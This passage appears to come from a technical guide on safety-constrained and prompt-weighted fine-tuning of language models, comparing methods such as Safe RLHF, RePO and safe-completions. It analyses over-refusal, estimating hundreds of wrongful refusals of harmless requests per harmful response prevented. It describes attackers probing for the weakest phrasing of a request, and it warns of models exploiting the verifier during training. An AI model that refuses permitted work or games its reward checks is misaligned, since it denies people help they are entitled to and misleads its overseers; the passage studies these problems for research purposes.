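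The same response can also be safe for one user and harmful to another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) therefore scores the likelihood that a particular user comes to harm separately from the severity of the harm. Advice to take on major debt gets the highest likelihood score if the user has no income. If a response helps a user harass a neighbour, the person harmed didn't send the prompt, so the weight should depend on how badly off the neighbour is. The limits on individual harm that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose could protect the neighbour, but only if the developer applies them to people other than users.

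### How a model can meet an average limit and stay unsafe

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and a second, called the cost model, to score harm. It then trains the language model to maximise average helpfulness while keeping the average harm score at or below a limit, usually zero. A response counts as safe if its own harm score is zero or less.

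Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, point out a flaw in this limit. If the responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe. The first response's extra margin of safety doesn't reduce the harm from the second, yet it lets the second cost rise to 10 before the model breaks the limit.

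In their tests, too, Safe RLHF brought the average cost of Alpaca-7B's responses down to −12.50, far below the limit, but 9% of the responses were still unsafe. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average cost was −6.92 and 23% of responses were unsafe.

### A penalty on every unsafe response

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method Peng and colleagues propose, replaces negative costs with zero before averaging:

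$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C,0)\big].$$

In the example, the costs become 0 and 5, so the penalty is 2.5. The penalty reaches zero only when every response is safe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) averages first and then replaces a negative result with zero, so its penalty in the example is $\max(-2.5,0)=0$. It justifies this order by arguing that enforcing safety on every response makes training focus on the worst violation, which is brittle. That objection applies to a rule based on the largest violation, but RePO averages over all violations.

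At each step, RePO samples a batch of responses and splits it by cost. On safe responses, training only increases helpfulness. On unsafe ones, it uses

$$\frac{\text{helpfulness term}-\lambda\times\text{cost term}}{1+\lambda}.$$

Safety gets half of the weight at $\lambda=1$ and about 94% at $\lambda=15$. The value of $\lambda$ rises with the average violation, up to a cap, and never falls.

This rule resembles sufficientarianism more than prioritarianism. Cutting a cost from 20 to 19 counts as much as cutting one from 1 to 0, and cuts below zero don't count. RePO therefore stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones but gives no extra priority to the worst violations.

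The table compares it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate DPO stages.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
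| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO was the safest method on both models by both measures. The cost model's figures are probably too favourable, because the same cost model guided the training. GPT-4o rated far fewer responses safe, though mostly on different prompts. All the test prompts came from safety datasets, so the results don't show whether RePO makes a model refuse ordinary requests.

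### Limits for each prompt and for the whole distribution

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, require the probability of a refusal to stay above a floor on each unsafe prompt and below a ceiling on each harmless prompt. Within these limits, training keeps the model close to a helpful reference model. Each training example has its own multiplier, which rises for as long as the example violates its limit. If the limit applied to the average across examples instead, they would all share one multiplier.

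An experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model compared separate limits with an average limit. Among the worst 5% of test examples, the average violation was 0.09 with separate limits and 0.31 with an average limit. The model with separate limits refused every unsafe prompt in one held-out set, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit reduced the win rate by 9%. Tightening the average limit isn't a good substitute for separate limits, because it left the largest violations almost unchanged in a different test on ranking search results.

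Some examples have wrong labels or conflict with the rest of training, so no model may be able to meet every limit. Hounie and colleagues therefore allow a violation of size $u$ at a penalty of $\beta u^2$. Four violations of size 1 add $4\beta$ to the loss, while one of size 4 adds $16\beta$. The weight on a violation grows in proportion to its size, so the rule is prioritarian below the required level. However, relaxing the limits reduced safety. On a second test set, the share of harmless responses was 96% with strict limits, 77% at $\beta=20$ and 60% at $\beta=10$.

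*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. The method sorts the costs from the reference model and the trained model, compares them rank by rank, and requires a weighted average improvement of at least 10. With equal weights, safe responses can still offset unsafe ones, because the formula counts any rank that gets worse as zero improvement. If the reference costs are 0 and 5 and the trained model's are −20 and 8, the improvements are 20 and 0. Their average of 10 meets the requirement, although the worst response is now more harmful.

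Putting more weight on the worst ranks reduces this problem. With Qwen2.5-3B, 93% of responses were safe after Safe RLHF, 92% with equal weights, 96% with weights that rose exponentially towards the worst ranks, and 97% with all the weight on the worst tail. Responses were less helpful than Safe RLHF's when all the weight was on the worst tail, but about as helpful with exponential weights. On HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts not used in training, a judge model rated the exponential version better in 28% of comparisons and Safe RLHF better in 20%, with ties in the rest.

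### Training on the worst responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies conditional value at risk to the model's responses. The method first trains the model on full batches of responses, so that it learns from good ones, then gradually reduces the share used to a chosen fraction with the lowest scores.

The main tests of risk-averse training used GPT-2, a small and old model, which had to continue texts without toxic language or negative sentiment. On the most toxic openings from two datasets, the average scores (higher is less toxic) were 2.06 and 2.83 after risk-averse training, compared with 1.69 and 2.56 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain on negative film reviews was larger but varied a lot between runs. Fluency fell slightly. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text worse, rose from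 44.3 to 47.4 on the film reviews, and it rose further when training used a smaller fraction of each batch.

Selecting the worst responses across a batch differs from selecting the worst responses to each prompt. Suppose four responses to one prompt have penalties of 1, 1, 1 and 3, and four responses to another all have a penalty of 8. The worst quarter of the batch is two responses to the second prompt. The worst quarter for each prompt is the 3 and one of the 8s. Selecting across the batch favours the worst-handled prompts, while selecting within each prompt guards against a rare bad response to any prompt.

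In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues use the second rule to train one model whose caution can be adjusted after training. They suggest strict settings for medical or legal advice and looser ones for casual conversation, where too much caution makes a model less helpful. With a 70-million-parameter model, the worst fifth of responses had an average safety score of 8.54, almost the same as the 8.58 from a model trained only for that setting, while a model trained on the worst nine-tenths scored 5.57. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also sets the trade-off between safety and helpfulness when the model is used, but leaves the base model's weights unchanged. With either method, the operator should control the setting, because a hostile user would choose the least cautious one.

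### Four rules, four verdicts

Suppose a developer has three models and measures how often each gives a safe response to dangerous requests in two equally common languages.

| Model | Language A | Language B | Sum of logarithms | Lowest rate | Average minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.84 | −0.18 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Second | 0.93 | 0.88 | −0.20 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Third | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

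The first model does best under the logarithm, the second under maximin, and the third under a group-fairness loss that penalises the gap between languages. None of the three meets a fixed requirement of 0.95 in each language.

The logarithm does little for language B because it is nearly straight at high success rates. A gain at 0.84 has only 1.18 times the weight of a gain at 0.99. With the exponential family, raising this ratio to nine would require a $\kappa$ of about 15, compared with 2.75 for success rates of 0.1 and 0.9. The gap penalty does worse, since the third model is less safe than the second in both languages.

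For severe harms, the fixed requirement seems the best starting point, since a model can be safer than the others and still be too dangerous to release. But a requirement doesn't rank the models that fail it, so training needs something like the squared penalty to show which changes are improvements. The requirement also gives no credit for safety beyond the required level, so that level should be higher for more severe harms.

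### Hostile users look for the weakest prompt

A developer can support worst-case training without believing in priority for the worse off, because hostile users, unlike ordinary ones, deliberately choose prompts that the model handles badly. Suppose someone can phrase the same dangerous request in three ways. The last three columns show the chance of a harmful response.

| Model | Safe rates for the three phrasings | One phrasing at random | Each phrasing once | Weakest phrasing once |
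|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 14% | 41% | 40% |
| Even | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 15% | 39% | 15% |

The right rule depends on how the attacker chooses phrasings. If the attacker picks one at random, the developer should maximise the average safe rate. If the attacker tries every phrasing once, the chance of staying safe is the product of the safe rates, so the developer should maximise the sum of their logarithms. If the attacker knows the weakest phrasing, only the lowest safe rate matters, so the developer should maximise that rate, a rule called maximin.

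Rare failures matter more when a user can keep retrying a prompt. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63% if each response has a 0.99 probability of being safe, and about 10% if that probability is 0.999.

This argument is strongest for severe harms that can follow from a single successful attempt, such as getting help with a weapon, and weak for insults, which mostly affect the person who provoked them. The developer also has to keep adding newly discovered phrasings to the training set.

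### What caution does to harmless requests

The main objection to worst-case training is that it makes a model refuse more harmless requests. A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe on dangerous prompts, so a safety score alone can't show whether it also refuses harmless ones.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is hostile. Extra training cuts the rate of harmful responses to hostile requests from 10% to 1%, but raises the refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 4%. In a million requests, this prevents 90 harmful responses and causes about 30,000 wrongful refusals, or 333 for each harmful response prevented. That may be worth it to prevent help with a weapon, but not to prevent an offensive joke. The people wrongly refused may also be those with the fewest other places to ask.

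Better responses can ease the trade-off. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where earlier models either complied or refused. Each response gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s.$$

Severe violations have $s=0$, so no amount of helpfulness can compensate for them. Minor violations have intermediate scores. A response with $h=0.9$ and $s=0.9$ earns 0.81, while a fully safe one with $h=0.6$ earns 0.6, so a less safe response can still earn more if it is helpful enough. A dangerous answer and a completely useless refusal both earn zero.

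In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of responses safe after this training and 87% after refusal training. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The remaining failures were also milder, with a third fewer responses rated clearly unsafe. On prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of those from the earlier model o3. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

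### When declining is the honest answer

Extra weight on low-scoring prompts can encourage dishonesty. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by answering "I don't know." A steep transform strengthens that incentive on the prompts where a guess is most likely to be wrong.

The developer can change the scores before adding weights. If admitting ignorance scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-c$, guessing has an expected score of $p-c(1-p)$, so it pays only when

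$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

At $c=1$ the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and at $c=9$ only if it is at least 90% sure. A higher $c$ suits questions where a confident error does serious damage.

Hounie and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a model must answer directly, call a software tool, ask for missing information or say that it lacks the right tool. They required the correct choice to be likely enough and each of the others unlikely enough on every example. Limiting only the average across examples made the model better at recognizing requests it couldn't meet but worse at asking for missing information, a difference that a single honesty score would have hidden. Separate limits for each example improved both more evenly.

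### Languages and social groups

An average can also hide a language in which the model is much less safe. Suppose a model responds safely to 98% of dangerous requests in its main languages, but to only 70% in a language that accounts for 2% of all dangerous requests. The overall rate is 97.4%, which would meet a 97% minimum. Speakers of that language would still receive more harmful responses, and anyone else could get them by translating a request. Weighting languages by frequency of use is therefore a poor choice here, even for a developer who cares only about total harm. The developer should also measure wrongful refusals in each language, because a model could meet the safety requirement by refusing most requests in the less safe language.

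Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, apply fairness weighting to stereotypes about social groups. Their method trains a model to notice and correct biased steps in its own reasoning. For each example $i$ in a batch of $B$, the margin $r_i$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the unbiased reasoning and away from the biased version. A fairness term then rewards equal margins through Jain's index, a measure from network engineering:

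$$\mathcal J=\frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{B\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

The index is 1 when all the margins are equal and falls as they spread out. It is meant to help the examples on which bias is hardest to remove, but it can also rise when the larger margins shrink and the smaller ones stay the same. For example, margins of 3 and 1 give an index of 0.8, and cutting the larger margin to 1 raises the index to 1. The full loss discourages this because it also rewards large margins. But in a two-example batch, the cut still lowers the combined preference and fairness loss if the fairness term has a weight above about 0.6.

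The trained model averaged 81.7 on six bias benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks, compared with 77.5 for Qwen3-8B. Its score rose from 52.2 to 65.8 on a test about credit decisions but fell from 72.4 to 72.1 on one about toxic comments. Most of the average gain came from supervised training on corrected examples, which brought the average to 80.6 before the fairness term had any effect. The stage that introduced the fairness term raised it only to 80.8, and further rounds of training on the model's own corrections added the rest. These results support training on examples of corrected bias, but provide little evidence that equalising the margins helps.

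## Running a weighted fine-tune and judging the result

Feng and colleagues could see how little their fairness term added because they measured the model after each stage of training. To isolate the effect of weighting prompts, a developer similarly needs to compare the weighted run with an unweighted run that is otherwise identical.

### The steps in order

1. Train the model with equal weights, at least twice, changing only the random seed.
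2. Sample responses from these baseline models and record the success rate of every prompt and every group.
3. Read the worst tenth of the prompts along with the model's responses, and repair or remove the faulty ones.
4. Decide whether the weights attach to prompts or groups and how steep they are, and write down the reason.
5. Cap the weights. Three times the average weight is a reasonable first limit.
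6. Train again with the weights, using the same starting model, prompts and computation.
7. Compare the models on held-out prompts, with fresh responses from each.

The unweighted run comes first because it may solve the problem. A prompt that the starting model fails but the unweighted model answers well needs no extra weight. If the repairs in step 3 change the data, the developer has to repeat the unweighted run on the repaired data, or the comparison will mix the effect of the weights with the effect of better data.

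### How many responses it takes to find the worst prompts

A prompt that the model solves 5% of the time has a 44% chance of getting no correct answer in 16 responses, and it then looks the same as a prompt the model can never solve. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues measured how unreliable lists of hard prompts are in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026). They trained a small model on 1,023 mathematics problems and counted a problem as hard if its success rate was at most 0.1. With 8 to 16 responses per problem, two independently sampled lists shared only 63% to 73% of the problems that appeared on either. They project that reaching 90% overlap would take 242 responses per problem, or about 248,000 in total.

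Most of this disagreement comes from sampling. With 32 responses per problem, lists from separately trained models overlapped by 75%, and two lists from the same model overlapped by only 80%. Chakma and colleagues also looked at 218 problems that an earlier procedure had excluded for earning no reward in training. In a later test with 128 responses per problem, the model solved 116 of them at least once.

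They recommend pooling all the responses to a prompt into one estimate instead of combining yes-or-no labels from several runs. In their data, 74 hard problems remained after dropping every problem that went unrewarded in at least one of five runs, while 228 remained after dropping only those that went unrewarded in all five.

A developer can save computation by measuring in two rounds. Sampling 16 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then 128 new ones to each of the lowest 200, takes 41,600 responses, compared with 128,000 for sampling 128 responses to every prompt. Measurement errors also affect smooth weights less than they affect a cut-off. With square-root weighting, a prompt at 0.09 gets only 11% more weight than one at 0.11, but a cut-off at 0.10 puts them in different groups.

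### Gains that appear without any training

Prompts that score worst on a few samples tend to score better the next time, even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the developer samples eight responses to each prompt. About 11% of prompts will have no successes. If the developer tests the same model again, those prompts will average 10%. A developer who compared their first score with the weighted model's score would credit the weights with a 10-point gain that came from chance.

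Fresh responses from both models remove this error, but not a subtler one caused by randomness in training. Some prompts are hard for one baseline run and easier for another run of the same recipe, so any new model, weighted or not, will tend to do better on the prompts where the first baseline happened to do worst. The second unweighted run in step 1 is used to measure this effect. The developer picks the worst prompts using the first baseline, then compares the weighted model with the second baseline.

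### Weights computed from estimates

Weighting a prompt by $1/\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is an estimate of its success rate $p$, gives a biased estimate of $1/p$. For a prompt of middling difficulty, the average weight is slightly too high, because underestimating $p$ raises the weight by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. For a very hard prompt, the average weight is too low, because the smallest nonzero estimate from 16 responses is 1/16, which caps the weight at 16. A prompt with no successes has no finite weight.

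| True success rate | Intended weight | Estimated from 16 earlier responses | Estimated from the 16 responses in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Ratio | 10 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

The third column averages over prompts with at least one success, as when a developer measures success rates before supervised fine-tuning. The last column applies to reinforcement learning and follows from the formula in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*.

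Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, extends that formula to the rest of Atkinson's family. If $K$ of $N$ responses are correct, the algorithm multiplies the gradient of each correct one by

$$\frac{\Gamma(N+\varepsilon)}{\Gamma(N)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(K)}{\Gamma(K+\varepsilon)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. At $\varepsilon=1$ this is $N/K$, the rule that MaxRL uses. The expected weight then equals the first $N$ terms of a series for $p^{-\varepsilon}$. With 16 responses and a success rate of 0.05, the square root keeps 80% of its intended weight (3.56 instead of 4.47), while the logarithm keeps only 56%. Milder curves are therefore easier to implement faithfully.

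When weights come from stored estimates, smoothing prevents infinite weights. Xiong and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each prompt's record and gradually discount old results as the model changes. With one imaginary success and one failure, a prompt with no successes in 16 responses gets an estimated success rate of 1/18, or 0.056. Discounting matters because outdated success rates direct effort to the wrong prompts, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) warns. The same survey notes that permanently removing solved prompts hides any later decline on them, so a developer should keep testing prompts that no longer get weight.

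Chance also affects how much a single response counts. With eight responses to a prompt, GRPO gives a correct response an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only correct one and 1.00 if it is one of four. *MaPP* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt's earlier record to average over the plausible numbers of correct responses. Together with a matching rule for choosing prompts, this improved average accuracy by up to 2.45 points over the strongest alternative, with the same number of responses.

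### Equal step sizes and equal computation

Changing the weights also changes the effective learning rate, so the learning rate needs to be tuned separately for each weighting rule. Suppose two prompts have success rates of 0.05 and 0.50, and their gradients are equally long and at right angles. With the same learning rate, one small step under the logarithm's weights of 20 and 2 raises the average success rate 11 times as much as a step under equal weights, but the step is also much longer. If both steps have the same length, as Zheng recommends for comparing objectives, the logarithm's weights raise the average 23% less than equal weights do.

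Weights can still change the length of the training step after they are rescaled to average 1. The weights of 20 and 2 become 1.82 and 0.18, and the step is still 29% longer than with equal weights. Many optimisers rescale updates themselves, which reduces the effect. The developer should tune the learning rate separately for each weighting rule, using the same number of trials for each.

The weighted run should also use no more computation than the baseline, including the computation used to estimate success rates. In tests by Xiong and colleagues on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their best method scored 47.6 on average, compared with 45.3 for GRPO with four responses per prompt, but each step took 2.8 times as long. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt reached 47.3, so sampling more responses gave most of the same gain. Another of their methods scored 46.5, compared with 46.1 for GRPO with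 eight responses per prompt, which used about as many responses.

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) gives a fuller account of the compute required. It uses a smaller model's success rates to pick prompts likely to get both right and wrong responses. Combined with a filter that discards groups of responses with uniform rewards, this saved about 875 responses per run. Preparing the estimates took 4,000 responses from the smaller model, so if every response takes the same compute, the method would produce a net saving by the fifth run. The results also show why training signals aren't enough to judge a method. With 16 runs per method, the estimates cut the share of early groups with uniform rewards by 55%, but the difference in final accuracy was 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.5.

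### Simpler methods that the weights have to beat

Balanced sampling is the first alternative to try when the weights apply to groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared it with group DRO on four classification datasets. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Method | Hair colour | Birds | MultiNLI | Comments | Average |
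|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Draw groups equally often | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Cut groups to equal size | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, cutting every group to the size of the smallest averaged 82.2%, compared with 81.3% for group DRO, and made each pass through the data about seven times faster.

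A developer can also keep the training unweighted and choose the settings and stopping point by accuracy on the worst group, which takes even less work. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, unweighted training lost 15.6 points on the worst group, more than twice the 7-point gap between it and group DRO. A developer therefore needs group labels on the validation data even if the training data has none. The final comparison should use a third set of prompts, because the best of many scores on the validation set is partly due to luck.

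In *DataFlex-RL*, the closest equivalent for language models, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on equal numbers of mathematics, logic and science prompts. They tested 13 configurations with 12 random seeds each. Ordinary GRPO raised the average over the three domains by 7.8 points. None of eight methods for selecting or reweighting responses clearly improved on that, with differences from −0.90 to +0.08 points. Three methods that adjusted the mix of domains during training gained 0.16 to 0.61 points over a fixed equal mix, but the intervals for all three gains included zero.

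These results are more useful as a reason for caution about small gains than as a test of prioritising hard prompts. None of the eight methods gives a prompt more weight the lower its success rate. One, for instance, keeps only prompts with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8. The closest to a prioritarian rule is the mixture method that mildly favours the domain with the lowest average reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, its formula makes the worst domain at most 2.7 times as likely to be sampled as the best. In the published scores, logic rose by 1.8 points under this method and mathematics fell by 1.0. A prioritarian might accept this kind of trade, which an overall average hides.

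Liang and colleagues also show how easily noise can make a method look best. One selection method led after three seeds but fell below the baseline after 12. With the same spread between runs, a 95% interval from three seeds is almost four times as wide as one from 12. The study's two controls, both with equal weights and an equal mix of domains, differed by 0.77 points, more than any method gained over its own control. Rankings also depended on the choice of benchmarks. For nine configurations of another model, the ranking on six benchmarks, five in mathematics and none in logic, tended to run opposite to the ranking on all 12.

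In reinforcement learning, a developer can also give hard prompts more responses without changing their weights. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, moving responses between prompts helped about as much as weighting did. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes a method that samples a few responses, then gives more to prompts whose responses so far are all correct or all incorrect. In its example, four questions share 16 responses, split two, two, five and seven. Such a rule can give as many extra responses to very easy prompts as to very hard ones, so a developer has to check which prompts got them.

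Better data is often the strongest alternative to weighting. Zhu and Kang found that making 10% of the reference answers wrong lowered accuracy by 1.5%, more than most of the differences between methods in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Leaving out the hardest prompts can also help. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training on easy and medium prompts beat training on the full dataset, which suggests that prompts the model almost never solves diluted the training signal. If a model trained without the hardest prompts also beats the weighted model on held-out hard prompts, weighting was the wrong way to improve performance on them.

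### Choosing between two models

Suppose the developer measures two models on four equally common groups of prompts. Model A, trained without prompt weights, has success rates of 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10. Model B, trained with prompt weights, has 0.85, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.18.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.575 | 0.570 |
| Uniform rate of equal value, square root | 0.51 | 0.53 |
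| Uniform rate of equal value, logarithm (geometric mean) | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Lowest group | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Average pass@8, if rates are the same within each group | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Only the plain average favours A, and very little inequality aversion is enough to make B better. On Atkinson's curve, B is better for any $\varepsilon$ above about 0.12. Under the insurance argument, the threshold is instead the fourth group's share of use. If the other three groups stay equally common, B gives more right answers once that share exceeds 29%.

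If each group has 250 held-out prompts with eight responses each, the gain of 0.08 on the fourth group has a standard error of about 0.011 from sampling responses, so it is clearly real for these two models. The difference of 0.005 in the averages has a standard error of about 0.006, so the true difference could easily be zero. Repeated training runs would show how much of either difference depends on the training seed.

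B seems the better choice if people in the fourth group get poor answers to most of their requests, or if the future mix of prompts is uncertain. The case for A is strongest if people in the first group rely on answers without checking them, because B raises their error rate from 10% to 15%. If the same people send all four kinds of prompt equally often and value the answers equally, B has no moral advantage.

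### What to report

A report on a weighted fine-tune should let a reader reconstruct the trade and judge whether the weights caused it. It should disclose:

- the reason for the weights, their formula, what they attach to, and the cap
- how many responses each success rate rests on, and how often the developer updated it
- which prompts the developer removed or repaired, and which groups they came from
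- the average success rate, the rate for each group and for the worst tenth of prompts, and pass@k for any $k$ that users will actually try
- how many prompts improved and how many got worse, and by how much
- the total computation, the learning rates tried, the number of seeds, and intervals for the differences
- the results of the simpler rivals.

The count of prompts that got worse needs its own control, because some prompts will appear to get worse by chance. Suppose every prompt has a true success rate of 0.50 and the model doesn't change. With eight responses before and eight after, 40% of prompts will appear to get worse, and 23% will appear to fall by at least 0.2. With 64 responses each time, only about 1% will appear to fall that far. The developer can report the same count for two unweighted runs to show how many declines to expect without weighting.

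### When to stop

The developer should set limits for stopping before training begins. One clear reason to stop is that the success rate for some task or group has fallen below the promised minimum, and a check for prompt interference can give early warning of this. Another is that training reward is rising but results on held-out prompts from the groups the weights were meant to help are not improving. The model may then be memorising answers or exploiting the verifier, so someone should read the newly accepted responses.

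Problems can also show up in the weights. If the effective number of prompts in a batch of 512 drops to 50, a few prompts dominate the update, and the developer should lower the cap or the steepness.

A fall in pass@100 means the model is losing the ability to solve some problems even with 100 attempts. Low entropy, meaning less varied output, is a weaker sign, since Decugis and colleagues found that it did not track pass@100. They found another warning sign in runs that pushed wrong responses down harder than they pushed right ones up. Accuracy in these runs rose quickly at first, but reward later declined, and 78% to 96% of the change in the model's output layer lay along a single direction, compared with about 61% in balanced runs.

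Slow early progress alone is a poor reason to stop, since MaxRL trailed the unweighted method for many passes through the school mathematics problems before overtaking it. But if the weighted model still hasn't improved on the chosen groups by the agreed computation limit, the developer should release the unweighted model or try one of the simpler alternatives.
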